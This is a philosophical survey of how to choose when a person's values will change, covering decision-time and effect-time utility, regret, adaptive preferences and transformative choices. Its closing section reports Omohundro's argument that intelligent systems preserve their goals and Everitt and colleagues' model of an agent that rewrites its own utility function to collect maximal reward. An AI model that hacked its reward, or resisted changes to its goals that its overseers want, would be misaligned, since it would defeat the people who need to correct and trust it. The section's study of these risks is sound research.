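It also matters that his cause seems good. Suppose instead that a young aristocrat cares only about his family's rank, expects to become a socialist, and signs a document that will stop him from ever giving away the land. His wife promises never to release him. On the decision-time rule he is as rational as the Russian, but he is much less appealing, and we may hope that his wife gives in. This suggests that part of our sympathy for the Russian comes from thinking that socialist ideals are better than a landowner's, and that losing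 them is a corruption. A defender of the rule can consistently say that both men are rational and only the Russian is admirable, but then our admiration for him is not evidence for the rule.

### Rationality and prudence

Prudence concerns what is good for a person over her life. On the present-aim theory, unlike the self-interest theory, it can be rational to do what one knows is imprudent. Suppose that how good a career is for Aneri depends on how well it suits her while she is in it. Police work then scores 8 and conservation 7, so joining the police would be slightly better for her. A defender of the decision-time rule can accept this but still say that she should choose conservation, because her own good is only one of the things she cares about. Parents who wear themselves out for their children may be doing something bad for themselves, but that doesn't make them irrational. So showing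 that the rule leaves someone worse off is not enough to object to it.

### Spite, narrowness and tastes

The rule does allow some choices that look worse than imprudent. If a young man despises the complacent person he expects to become, and really wants to ruin his health or spend his savings out of spite, his present utilities will favour doing so. On the Critical version of the present-aim theory, Parfit can say that reason requires the young man to care equally about all the parts of his life, though not above everything else. The Russian may then give away his land, but nobody may make their own older self suffer for nothing. This protects the later self's welfare without taking his ideals into account.

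The drawback is that the theory no longer takes a person's utilities as given. Parfit later went further with his "agony argument" against the view that a person has reason only to satisfy present desires (discussed in Edward 2022). It is hard to accept, as someone who keeps the plain decision-time rule must, that the spiteful young man is imprudent, and perhaps wrongs his older self, but makes no mistake in his reasoning.

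Another objection is that the rule confines people to their present outlook. Pettigrew writes that he has struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He would now dislike having less time with his friends, but he has seen some of them become parents and come to value time with their child more. If he decides only by his present values, he may never take up a way of life that he would value once he was living it.

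Defenders can reply that present values are often less narrow than this objection suggests. Many people want to grow or to stay open to change, as Giang does when he wishes he valued frivolity more, and this wish is part of their present utilities. On the Deliberative version, a person should also correct for ignorance by asking what he would want if he knew what parents' lives were like. These replies don't cover someone who knows what such lives are like and is still content with a narrow one. But if she keeps to it and her values stay the same, she will never wish she had chosen differently. Only people with other values could then complain, and it is not clear why she should defer to them.

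Tastes seem to make more trouble for the rule of using the values held at the time of decision. It would be silly to choose Friday's ice cream by Monday's tastes. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) discusses preferences that will reverse within two hours, and suggests that we should sometimes use our current utilities, sometimes the later ones and sometimes both.

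The defender replies that one rule can cover all these cases, because nearly everyone now wants their later tastes to be met. On Monday, the man already prefers to have chocolate on Friday. Parfit explains that such wishes are common because we want many of the things we expect to enjoy only if we will still want them when we get them, since they would otherwise give us no satisfaction. The bachelor's wish to marry in Bykvist's example is one such desire. Ideals are not conditional in this way. So a person who follows her present desires will usually defer to her later tastes but stand by her present ideals, which is what most of us think she should do.

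This is probably the best argument for the rule, but it relies on people having the right present wishes. Suppose Erik really wants to be on a rollercoaster at ninety, even though he knows he will be miserable. The offer still has an expected utility of 1 on his present values, so by this rule he should accept it. A defender could say that hardly anyone is like this, but the rule would still be wrong in Erik's case. Or she could say that his wish is irrational, like indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. But then his later dislike of the ride counts against accepting the offer whether or not he cares about it now, as supporters of the effect-time utility function claim, at least for tastes.

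## What speaks for using the values held when the effects arrive?

Erik's wish to ride a rollercoaster at ninety won't make the ride any less miserable when he is ninety. This suggests that he should judge the trip by the values he will have when he takes it. The effect-time rule extends the idea to every choice. The person scores what happens at each time with the utility function she will have at that time, adds up the scores and takes the expectation:

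V(a) = Σₛ Σₜ P₀(s given a) × Uₜ(what happens at time t in s, if she chooses a)

She still uses the credences she has when she chooses, and the formula leaves out discounting. If she is unsure what she will value later, each state s also specifies her later values, so she averages over those possible values as she does over the weather.

The effect-time rule judges each career by the values Aneri would hold while working in it, so police work scores 8 and conservation 7. This assumes that her values change soon after she joins the police. Suppose instead that she works for forty years, and that police work scores 3 a year until her values change and 8 a year afterwards. If the change takes eight years, police work averages (8 × 3 + 32 × 8) / 40 = 7, and the two careers tie. If it takes longer, even the effect-time rule favors conservation.

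The rule also reverses several verdicts reached by using present values. Fernando should leave his pension free for his children, and the woman planning her retirement should buy the house by the sea. The young man who wants to ruin his health to spite his older self should not do so, and we can say this without first showing that his spite is irrational. But the young Russian should keep his estates, a verdict that many of his admirers will find hard to accept.

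### Reasons that are still to come

In the second part of *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), on prudence, Nagel argued against the view that only a person's present desires give her reasons to act. MacIntosh's *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (2001) lists the consequences that Nagel thought absurd. If the view were true, a person could have a reason to prepare for something she knows she will have reason not to do when the time comes. She could lack any reason to prepare for something she knows she will want. She could even have a reason to do today what she expects to have reason to undo tomorrow.

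Nagel instead holds that reasons are timeless. In his example, a coming holiday in Italy is a reason to speak Italian on arrival and also a reason to learn it now. Piper, in *Nagel's Internalism*, adds that it is then a reason to enrol in a beginners' course. The traveller has these reasons even if she feels no enthusiasm for the language now. Nagel thinks that if she denied having a reason to enrol, she would be treating her future self as less real than her present one.

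Nagel also gives an example of a present desire that seems to provide no reason to act. Someone has a short-lived desire today to eat a persimmon tomorrow, and Nagel considers it clearly irrational to act on that desire. His opponents, often called Humeans after David Hume, can't just disregard present desires about the future, because they use such desires to explain why people save for old age. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) replies that Humeans can account for both prudence and other conduct that comes from present desires about the future.

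MacIntosh defends the Humean side differently. He argues that a person's present values limit which values she can rationally acquire. She should keep or drop a value depending on which serves that value best. For example, a man who wants to attract women, but looks less attractive because he wants it, should try to stop wanting it. MacIntosh concludes that certain conflicts between present and later values can't arise for a rational person, and that the rest never justify absurd choices. But Aneri's values would change because she spent her days among police officers, whether or not the change served her present values. MacIntosh could call that change irrational, but people's values do change in this way, and they still have to decide in advance what to do about it.

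Nagel seems right that a foreseen reason can matter before it arrives, but his argument doesn't establish the effect-time rule. If reasons are timeless, Fernando's present reason to give to charity will still be a reason when he retires, just as his later reason to provide for his children is a reason today. Both reasons would then bear on his decision, which is closer to combining his values than to using only the later ones. The effect-time rule needs the further premise that a value counts in evaluating what happens at a time only if the person holds it at that time.

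### Hare's requirement and equal concern

Hare's *requirement of prudence* makes this premise a demand on rational people. They must have an overriding present preference that neutralises their now-for-then preferences, which are their present preferences about what happens later. Someone who meets the requirement is moved by a preference she has today, though its content depends on what she will want later, and this answers the worry that later values can't motivate her. The decision-time and effect-time rules also give the same result for her, because what she most wants now is to defer to her later values.

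The two rules differ only for people who fail to meet the requirement, and Hare has to show that they are making a mistake. Conditional Reflection would show this, since it says that fully understanding a later preference produces a matching one now. This is plausible for pain, because if I vividly imagine tomorrow's toothache, I want to avoid it today. It is less plausible for ideals, since the young Russian may fully understand what it will be like to want his estates and still want to give them away. So Hare's requirement is more convincing when the later preference is about an experience than when it is about what is worth doing.

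A related argument starts from fairness between the parts of a life. According to Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, prudence demands equal concern for all parts of one's life, so the date of a benefit does not matter in itself. Sidgwick held that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". The traditional justification is that the person who makes a sacrifice is compensated for it. A patient who puts up with the dentist this week is herself spared a toothache next year. If one person suffers for another's benefit, the first gets nothing in return, which is why many philosophers accept such trade-offs within a life but not between lives.

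Compensation seems to require that the benefit be worth something to the person when she receives it. If Erik pays £50 today for a ride he hates at ninety, the ride doesn't compensate him. But equal concern for all times doesn't settle what is good for someone at any of them. Brink points out that temporal neutrality is compatible with every theory of the good, including theories that list goods such as knowledge and friendship regardless of what the person wants. Someone could be neutral between the parts of Aneri's life and still think self-direction is good for her in all of them. Compensation also works less well when ideals change. If the young Russian doesn't sign, he gives up something he thinks just in return for an estate he now regards as worthless.

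### When does a satisfied desire benefit someone?

Philosophers of well-being have debated a claim very close to the missing premise. Many hold that a person is better off when she gets what she wants. But as *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* explains, people often get what they wanted after they have stopped wanting it. Philosophers who hold this view have to say whether such people benefit, and if so when.

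Chris Heathwood argues that a person benefits from a thing only if she wants it while she has it, a view called *concurrentism*. Suppose a man has looked forward for thirty years to loud rock music at his fiftieth birthday party, but wants easy listening when the day comes. According to concurrentism, easy listening is better for him, and his thirty years of wanting rock make no difference. If concurrentism is right about benefit, and a person should choose whatever will benefit her most, then she should choose by the values she will hold when the effects arrive.

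Dale Dorsey disagrees. In his example, someone wants in January 2010 to climb Mount Everest in 2012. During 2011 he develops an aversion to the climb, but others force him to do it anyway. Dorsey holds that things benefit people at the times when they want them, so the climb made 2010 go better for this man, although it happened two years later. We can add his aversion to the calculation. If satisfying the old desire is worth 6 and the aversion counts for −9, the climb leaves him 3 worse off. If the aversion counts for −4, it leaves him 2 better off, even though he hated it. Concurrentists can reasonably say that this last result is wrong and that his old desire should not count at all.

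Eden Lin has proposed a compromise in which a person benefits from a satisfied desire about the past while she has the desire, and from a satisfied desire about the future when the desired thing happens. *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits* objects that this gives implausible answers about how much a satisfied desire benefits someone. For a person making a decision, though, whether she benefits matters more than when. If satisfying a desire she no longer has can still add to her total welfare, she can't ignore that desire, whenever the benefit occurs.

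In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Forrester makes concurrentism stricter by also requiring the person to be aware that her desire is satisfied while it is satisfied. On this view, if a woman wants her brother's operation abroad to succeed, she gets no benefit from its success until she hears about it. An effect-time rule based on this version would ignore every effect the person never learned of, including the ones she cared about most.

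Another way to defend the premise is to replace desires with feelings. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguish *decision utility*, the weight that an outcome has in someone's choice, from *experienced utility*, how good or bad an experience feels. They propose measuring experienced utility moment by moment and adding it up over time. If one hour rates 4 throughout and another rates 2, the total is 6, whatever the person expected beforehand.

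Measuring feelings as they occur avoids the distortions that memory can introduce. In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, they did the same but then kept the hand in for thirty more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and some more. The effect-time rule, applied to experienced utility, favours the shorter trial. Memories still count, but only for how they feel when the person has them.

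Experienced utility gives the rule very strong support when only feelings matter, as with Erik's ride. It gives little support in Fernando's case, because he isn't trying to find out whether charity or inheritance will feel better when he is seventy.

### Uncertain tastes and longer menus

Economists have studied a simpler form of deference to later values, in which a person must decide how many options to keep without knowing what she will want. Suppose she is booking a restaurant for tomorrow. She is equally likely to have either of two tastes, and she will find out which when she sits down.

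| Tomorrow's taste | Credence | Fish | Meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers fish | 0.5 | 10 | 3 |
| Prefers meat | 0.5 | 2 | 9 |

A restaurant that serves only fish is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 to her, and one that serves only meat is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 6. If a restaurant serves both, she can order whichever she then prefers, so it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5. The extra 3.5 is the value of leaving the decision to her later self. In general, a menu A is worth

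V(A) = Σᵢ pᵢ × (the highest utility uᵢ of any item in A)

where pᵢ is her credence that she will have the utility function uᵢ.

In 1979 the economist David Kreps asked when a person's ranking of menus fits this pattern. The lecture slides *Dynamic choice* give two conditions. The first is that adding items never makes a menu worse. The second is that if an addition makes no difference to a menu, it still makes no difference when the menu has more items. For example, if a second fish dish adds nothing to a menu that already has fish, it must also add nothing to a menu that has that fish and meat. When there are finitely many items and the person's ranking is complete and consistent, these conditions hold if and only if we can represent her as scoring each menu by adding up the utility of its best item under each of several possible utility functions.

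The diner's ranking can't come from one known taste. If it did, a menu would be worth as much as its best dish, and two restaurants worth 6 each would be worth 6 together, not 9.5. But her ranking doesn't reveal her credences. Doubling both utilities in the bottom row of the table has the same effect on her ranking of menus as raising her credence in that taste from 1/2 to 2/3. Someone who watched her choose restaurants could not tell whether she thought the taste for meat more likely or expected it to be stronger. To use the effect-time rule, she has to separate likelihood from strength, so she needs a common scale for the two tastes.

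Kreps's result shows that a person can rank menus in a stable and sensible way now while leaving the choice of dish entirely to her later tastes, but not that she must defer to those tastes. Her ranking of menus is itself a present preference, so the decision-time rule can accommodate it too.

The condition that longer menus are never worse also fails for people who fear temptation. Someone who wants to eat well may prefer a restaurant that serves only salad to one that serves salad and pizza. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modelled such choices in 2001 by giving each dish a number u for how much the person values it in advance and a number v for how strongly it tempts her. A menu is worth the highest u + v among its dishes, minus the highest v. Suppose salad has u = 8 and v = 0, while pizza has u = 3 and v = 4. The salad menu is worth 8 and the pizza menu is worth 7 − 4 = 3. The menu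 with both is worth 8 − 4 = 4, because she would still order the salad but have to resist the pizza.

A defender of the effect-time rule can accept much of this. The rule counts effects at every later time, so it includes the effort of resisting, the pleasure of the pizza if she gives in, and the regret the next morning. If the regret outweighs the pleasure, her later values favour the salad restaurant. But if she would eat the pizza happily and never regret it, the rule gives her no reason to avoid it, however much she now wants to be someone who eats well.

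### Chinara's novel

Pettigrew thinks the rule puts too much emphasis on satisfying preferences in the moment. His character Chinara is deciding whether to write a novel. While she is writing it, she will strongly want to have written a book but care little for the writing itself or for half-finished novels. Once the book is done, she will no longer care much about having written one. So she will never have the finished book while strongly wanting it.

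Suppose the novel takes three years to write and adds nothing once it is finished. Suppose also that each year of writing is worth 2 to her while she lives it, compared with 4 for a year spent on other things. On the effect-time rule, writing the novel is worth 6 and not writing it is worth 12, so she should not start. Pettigrew thinks this verdict is mistaken, because she would spend every day working towards what she then values most. He claims only that writing the book would not be irrational, not that she has to write it.

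Most writers enjoy making progress. If Chinara valued each chapter when she finished it, those chapters would raise the score of her working years, and writing might be the right choice under the rule. Most long projects are like this, but assuming it here changes the example. People also work for things they will never see, such as a cathedral that will take two centuries to build, and it seems wrong to say that their work is worthwhile only if they enjoy doing it.

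Bruckner (2013), in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, offers a different reason to think the book benefits Chinara. He argues that satisfying a past desire now can make a person's past go better. Many desires take time to satisfy, and he thinks that once we accept this, we should also accept longer gaps between a desire and its satisfaction. The finished book would then improve the years in which Chinara wanted it. Bruckner defends this view against the objection that it requires backward causation. But even if he is right, his view doesn't support the effect-time rule, because it counts a desire Chinara no longer has when the book appears.

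In a footnote, Pettigrew considers changing the rule so that each self scores the person's whole life, including the parts that other selves live through, and we add up the scores. Chinara's writing selves would then score the life with the finished book highly, which might make it the better choice. Pettigrew does not object to this version, because it is a form of the aggregate answer he favours. For the same reason, it no longer supports using effect-time values alone. In Aneri's case, if we count one present self and one later self, conservation gets 7 + 7 = 14 and police work gets 3 + 8 = 11, so the recommendation changes to conservation. If we count many later selves, police work can again get the higher total.

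### Contentment with less

Another objection is that people often become content by giving up hope. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls preferences *adaptive* when they adjust in this way to what a person can get. He worries about measuring how well off people are by how far they get what they want, since having little may have led them to want little.

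The effect-time rule seems to reward this process. Imagine a violinist who can stay in a city with several orchestras or move to a town that has none. In the city she would keep her ambitions, satisfy some of them and rate her life 7. In the town she would be unhappy for a few months, then stop caring about music and rate her life 8. Under the rule, she should move as long as the unhappy months don't outweigh the gain. The numbers are the same as Aneri's, and we might wonder whether a contented police officer has come to appreciate conformity or has just stopped hoping for self-direction.

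Elster separates adaptation that a person doesn't notice from deliberate attempts to shape one's own desires, as the Stoics recommended. He thinks unnoticed adaptation tends to make people think less of what they can't have, while deliberate change tends to make them think more of what they can have. Aneri could use this difference to judge her later 8. It deserves to count if she would come to see more in discipline and shared rules, but whether it should count is more doubtful if she would only stop noticing what she had lost.

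In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational. A runner whose injury ends her career may come to love chess, and it would be odd to tell her that chess isn't really good for her just because she took it up when she couldn't run. Bruckner's test is whether the person endorses the preference, and the runner passes if she thinks about how she came to love chess and is still glad that she does.

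The runner passes the test, but so may some of the people the objection was about. Someone who has lowered her hopes far enough may endorse having done so. If we ignored her endorsement because we thought she had lost something valuable, we would be judging her later values by another standard, which defenders of the effect-time rule would have to specify. They could instead accept that her contentment is real and say it should count in full. That is easier to believe about an injury that has already happened than about a loss someone can still avoid.

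### Effects after death and effects that last

Some effects arrive when the person has no values at all. If a woman leaves money in her will to plant a forest, the trees will grow after her death, when no later self exists to score them. Under the effect-time rule they score 0, so the rule gives no reason to plant them rather than leave the land bare. On Forrester's version of concurrentism, the trees also add nothing to her well-being, because she will never be aware of them.

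The simplest reply is to limit the rule to prudence. The forest won't benefit the woman, but she can have other reasons to plant it, such as concern for the people who will walk there. This is plausible, but those reasons come from what she values now, so the effect-time rule can't be a complete guide to choice. Two other replies are to use the last values she held, or to follow Bruckner and count the forest as improving the years in which she wanted it. Both let a desire count after the person has stopped having it, which makes it hard to explain why Fernando's wish to help charities shouldn't count after he retires.

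Effects that last through several changes of value are less of a problem. Suppose someone buys a remote cottage and, as their values change, gets a utility of 8 a year from it for ten years, −3 a year for the next five and 4 a year for another ten. The rule doesn't need a single time of effect, because it scores each year by the values held that year. The total is 80 − 15 + 40 = 105.

The sum works less well if the value of a life depends on how its parts fit together. Brink describes the view that a life is better when its failures come before its successes than when the same failures and successes come in the opposite order. If a year of success or failure scores the same in either order, the effect-time rule gives both lives the same total. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, avoids this limitation by applying prudence first to a person's whole life and only derivatively to single acts. For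 him, the most prudent life is the one that best coordinates and satisfies past, present and future desires. But desires can then count even when the person no longer has them, so Bricker's prudent person can't simply follow the values she will hold when the effects arrive.

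## What if the choice itself changes the values?

Under the effect-time rule, Aneri should judge each job by the values she will have while doing it. But those values depend on which job she takes, so she has no single utility function to use until she has chosen.

Aneri can still use the rule if she scores each option with the function that it would bring. If Uₐ is the utility function she would have after choosing a, then the value of a is

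V(a) = Σₛ P₀(s given a) × Uₐ(a and s)

This gives 8 for police work and 7 for conservation, the scores on which joining the police ranked higher. We can call them *lived scores*, since each comes from a self who leads that life.

Alternatively, Aneri could ask whether she would endorse an option after taking it, meaning that her new utility function would rank it above the alternative. She would come to prefer whichever job she took, so both options pass this test, and it doesn't help her decide.

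The endorsement test at least requires her only to compare two numbers from the same utility function. Lived scores come from different functions, so comparing them requires a common scale, and a small error in setting that scale could erase a one-point lead.

### Big decisions

Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) describes the most serious choices of this kind. For Ullmann-Margalit, a big decision changes the core of what a person believes and wants, and it can't be reversed. The person knows this when she decides, and the option she turned down continues to matter to her afterward. Ullmann-Margalit calls making such a choice *opting* and distinguishes it from *drifting*, in which someone ends up with a different life through a series of small steps, without ever seeing herself as making a large choice.

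She thinks big decisions pose a problem because the person before the choice and the person after it may each be consistent but judge by different standards. Neither standard is the obvious one to use in deciding whether the choice was rational.

Having a child fits her definition better than Aneri's choice does, since police officers can resign. But Aneri would still have to decide which utility function to use for a job she could leave after a year, so the problem doesn't depend on the choice being irreversible. Pettigrew therefore discusses a wider class of choices, those that a person knows are very likely to change her values.

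### Regret whichever way one chooses

Pettigrew's character Cheragh has spent five years imagining a great novel. The book would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise them, and it would not meet the higher ones. If she writes it, she will wish she hadn't, and if she doesn't, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. The philosophers Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call decisions like hers *self-frustrating* and decisions like Aneri's *self-reinforcing*.

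Neither of Cheragh's options passes the endorsement test, but their lived scores can still differ. Suppose, using made-up numbers on a single scale, that if she writes the novel, she will rate the life with it 3 and the life without it 5, and that if she doesn't, she will rate them 8 and 6. The lived scores are then 3 for writing and 6 for not writing, so she should not write it. If becoming a writer instead made her like both lives more, and she rated them 7 and 9, she would regret the novel just as much, but writing would have the higher lived score, 7 to 6.

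Bykvist defends this kind of comparison in his 2006 paper, using the example of a person who will be sorry whether she marries or stays single. He explains why preferences matter to prudence, rejects several theories about such cases, and concludes that what counts is how someone feels about a life while leading it.

Bykvist (2007) shows that two attractive principles about well-being conflict when preferences depend on the life chosen. One is that a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it. The other, *Dominance*, is that if she would prefer one life to another whichever of them she led, the preferred life is better for her. Using his numbers, suppose she must choose between living in a village and living in a city. In the village, she would feel neutral about village life (0) and dislike the thought of the city (−2). In the city, she would like her life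 there (6) but like the thought of the village even more (8).

She would prefer village life wherever she lived, so by Dominance it is better for her. But she would favour city life if she lived in the city, and be neutral about village life if she lived in the village. So city life is good for her and village life is not, which means village life can't be better.

Bykvist gives up Dominance. He imagines someone who would detest two lives equally if she led one of them, and love both equally if she led the other. She would be indifferent between them either way, but it would be absurd to call them equally good for her. Dominance can also rank options in a circle. Suppose someone would rank gardening first, teaching second and nursing third if she became a teacher. As a nurse she would rank teaching first, nursing second and gardening third, and as a gardener she would rank nursing first,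 gardening second and teaching third. Dominance then makes teaching better than nursing, nursing better than gardening, and gardening better than teaching, so no job is best even though each ranking is consistent.

He also rejects other solutions. If a person's actual preferences decide, police work is better for Aneri if she joins the police, and conservation is better if she doesn't. She would have to know what she was going to do before she could work out what to do, which would leave her nothing to deliberate about. Another solution is to average her possible selves' ratings of each life. In the case of equal hatred and equal love, one self rates both lives at −20 and the other rates both at 20, so each life averages zero even though she would hate living one and love living the other.

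He proposes to compare only the lived scores, meaning the score each life gets from the self who would lead it. In a grid with a row for each possible self and a column for each life, these scores lie on the diagonal. This *diagonal* rule can't rank lives in a circle, because each life gets a single score. It also doesn't always need a full common scale. If someone would dislike being married once she was married and like being single if she stayed single, she should stay single, even if the strengths of the two attitudes are hard to compare. One consequence, which Bykvist states in *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, is that a life can be better for someone even if she wouldn't rank it higher while leading it.

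Cheragh might object that the diagonal rule ignores her regret. Bykvist replies that the scores are for whole lives, so the 3 she gives to life with the novel already includes how she feels about living with the regret. Subtracting a further penalty for regret would count it twice. It could also lower her score because of lives she could never have. If a person who loves her life would love some blissful but unattainable life far more, a large enough penalty would make her good life count as bad.

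This is a good answer if regret matters only because Cheragh would have to live with it, but her regret may also be evidence about the book's quality. Writing a novel may make her a better judge of novels, and if she expects to think the book poor once she is a better judge, she has some reason now to doubt that it would be as good as she imagines. Her later opinion gives her this reason only if it reflects greater expertise rather than fussier standards.

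The diagonal rule also leaves out the values Aneri holds when she chooses. To keep the problem manageable, Bykvist assumes that a person has the same attitudes throughout each possible life, and he says that his solution doesn't deal with conflicts between attitudes at different times. His grid therefore has a row for the police officer and a row for the conservation officer, but none for Aneri at the time of her choice. The grid can show which life would be better for her, but not that she should ignore what she values today.

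### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often defend a choice by saying that they will be glad of it later. Elizabeth Harman examined this reasoning in a 2009 paper, and Pettigrew discusses it using a case similar to one of hers. Deborah has decided to have a baby and can try to become pregnant now or in three months. She has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around the age of forty. If she waits, there will be no such risk. At present she would much rather wait. But if she had a child now, she would probably love that child so much that she would not wish to have had a different one.

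| Whose utility function | Pregnant now | Pregnant in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Deborah now, as she chooses | 1 | 8 |
| Deborah later, if she becomes pregnant now | 10 | 4 |
| Deborah later, if she waits | 4 | 10 |

The numbers are illustrative, but they follow Pettigrew's assumption that Deborah would value either child equally once she had that child. Deborah might reason that she would later prefer having become pregnant now, so she would be glad of it, and so it is all right to do it. The first step is fine, because Pettigrew takes being glad of a choice to mean giving its result a higher utility than the result of the alternative. The mistake is to infer that the choice is all right because she would be glad of it.

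Deborah's later gladness can't make it mandatory to become pregnant now, since she would be equally glad if she waited. To argue that it is even permissible, she relies on the gap between the 10 and the 4 in the middle row. But the 4 is a mother's rating of a different child, one she never had. If Deborah waited, she would have that child and rate the outcome 10. Each choice therefore scores 10 by the values she would hold after making it, so her later gladness favours neither. Her present preference favours waiting by 8 to 1, so unless her present values count for nothing, she should wait, even though she would also be glad if she became pregnant now.

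Pettigrew uses a choice between two books to show that expecting to be glad of a choice can mislead a person even when they have no present preference. A bleak novel would leave him in low spirits and a frothy one would cheer him up, but he would be glad to have read whichever he picked. Suppose that after reading the bleak novel he would value it at 2 and the frothy one at 1, while after reading the frothy novel he would value it at 8 and the bleak one at 4. He should read the frothy one, because he would then value the book he had read at 8 rather than 2.

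Someone might try to repair the argument by requiring that the person would be glad to have chosen one option *and* sorry to have chosen the other. Pettigrew has a counterexample to this too. A story about two friends would make him happy by reminding him of his closest friendship, but he would then wish he had read one about a large group. The story about the group would sadden him because his own friends have scattered, but he would think the story about two friends would have been worse. Suppose he would rate the pair 7 and the group 9 after reading the first story, and the pair 1 and the group 2 after reading the second. He would prefer the group either way. Yet he should read about the pair, because he would rate that story 7 once he had read it, and the story about the group only 2 once he had read that.

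This sounds paradoxical because the rule recommends an option he knows he will rank below the alternative. Pettigrew answers that preferring the other outcome is different from thinking one made the wrong decision. Someone who has read about the two friends can wish for the other book and still agree that he chose well, given how each book would have affected him. In another of his examples, a diner chooses between two menus. One serves lemon sorbet and comes with a pill that makes her love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The other serves chocolate ice cream and comes with a pill that makes her hate both, chocolate slightly less. She will prefer chocolate whichever menu she orders, but she should obviously order the one with lemon.

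The pill example shows that a ranking of desserts is a poor guide to which dinner to have. It is less persuasive about ideals, because pleasure is plausibly all that matters in it. The diner who took the first pill would probably still prefer her whole dinner, pill included, to the other one, so she doesn't reject what she chose. Cheragh, by contrast, would look back on her whole life with the novel and wish she had lived the other life.

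Harman accepts the everyday version, in which someone goes for a run because he will be glad he did, and rejects reasoning like Deborah's. Pettigrew thinks both arguments are invalid as they stand. The runner must add either that he doesn't now prefer to stay in and watch a film, or that he will value having run for long enough to outweigh that preference. He must also add that he would value the run more after running than he would value the film after watching it. In ordinary life these premises are often true and too obvious to state, which may be why the reasoning seems sound when applied to a run.

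If hardship made Deborah's bond with the sick child slightly stronger, so that she rated that outcome 11, the lived scores would no longer tie as they do in the table. They would favour becoming pregnant now. That is a serious problem for anyone who decides by lived scores alone. One can reply that the child's future illness matters apart from anything Deborah feels. But this reply faces what Parfit called the *non-identity problem*. If she waited, a different child would be born, so it is hard to say that conceiving now makes the sick child worse off than that child would otherwise have been.

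*The Varieties of Prudence* (2024) explores an apparent counterpart of this problem in choices that affect only one person's life. If Aneri joins the police, the officer she becomes can hardly complain that she would have been better off in conservation, since a self with her values would not have existed there. Lived scores don't require anyone to have a complaint, because they compare how well each possible self would do. But Aneri is then partly choosing which self to bring about, and it isn't obvious that she should base that choice only on which self would be more satisfied.

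### Values that are easy to satisfy

If satisfaction is all that counts, a person could improve her score by becoming easy to satisfy. Suppose a clinic offers Aneri a pill that would make her love any job and rate it 10. If she took it, whatever job she accepted would score higher than the 8 she could get from police work. The pill would also spare her any regret, because she would never prefer another job to her own. Yet she might refuse it because she wants to keep caring whether her work is worth doing.

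Some philosophers accept that prudence can involve changing one's desires. Bricker holds that a prudent person also makes himself want what he gets. Heathwood (2024) asks whether adjusting one's desires to the world is as prudent as adjusting the world to one's desires, in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change…*. Someone who learns to enjoy vegetables, or to stop wanting a promotion she won't get, seems sensible. So the trouble with the pill must be more specific than that it changes her to suit her circumstances.

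Part of the answer may be that not every satisfied preference is a benefit. Bykvist points out that we prefer having no headache to having one, but most of us feel neutral about not having a headache. If getting what she preferred always made a person's life better, she could improve her life by acquiring preferences against headaches and then not having any. He avoids this by counting only what a person positively favours. This blocks some easy ways of raising a score, but it doesn't rule out the clinic's pill, which would make Aneri positively love her work.

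She could also question the 10. If she would be indifferent between all jobs, her utility function over them would be flat, and a flat function represents the same preferences whether its value is 10, 0 or −10. Only a common scale with a meaningful zero can distinguish loving every job from not caring about any. But the pill could still score 10 on such a scale.

A stricter rule would count only values that a person forms in an informed and autonomous way. Bykvist's model assumes that all its preferences have already passed some such test. But the police officer's regard for conformity would come from spending every day among colleagues who share it, and that isn't clearly more autonomous than knowingly taking a pill. Aneri could exclude the pill because it would leave her unable to tell good work from bad, but she would then be relying on a standard that doesn't come from her later values.

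There may also be no single verdict on the changed values. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be objectionable for a person from one point in her life and unobjectionable from another. This fits Aneri's case well, since she would object to the pill before taking it but not afterwards, though she has to decide while she still objects.

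### An agent that can rewrite its utility function

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system would tend to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions pursue them too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that whether an agent does so depends on how it evaluates the future.

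In their model, an agent acts and receives an observation at each step. Its utility function assigns each step a number from 0 to 1, and the agent adds up these numbers, multiplying by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Each action also selects the agent's utility function for the next step, which can be the current one or any other. They compare three ways of valuing a course of action.

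| Type of agent | Utility function used to score the future | Allows for how a modification would change its later behaviour? | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either way | Favours it |
| Ignorant | The present one | No | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | Yes | Avoids harmful changes |

The hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives 1 to everything. It then receives the largest total the model allows, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), whatever it does in the world. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a program that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command for changing its utility function. Suppose γ is 0.9 and good play would earn an average of 0.6 at each step. Playing well is then worth 6 and issuing the command is worth 10.

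The realistic agent uses its original utility function to score what would follow the command. Its future version would be content with any move and so would play badly, scoring perhaps 0.1 a step by the original function. Ignoring the first move, the command is worth 1 and playing well is worth 6, so the agent doesn't issue the command. The ignorant agent also uses its original function, but it assumes that it will keep playing well however it changes itself. It therefore rates changing and not changing as equally good, and could accidentally make itself play badly.

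To protect its original goal, an agent must both foresee how its later self will act and judge that future by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues note that a hedonistic agent would rewrite itself even if it predicted its later behaviour correctly. Parfit's young Russian does both when he signs away his land, because he expects his older self to act on different ideals and judges the future by his present ones.

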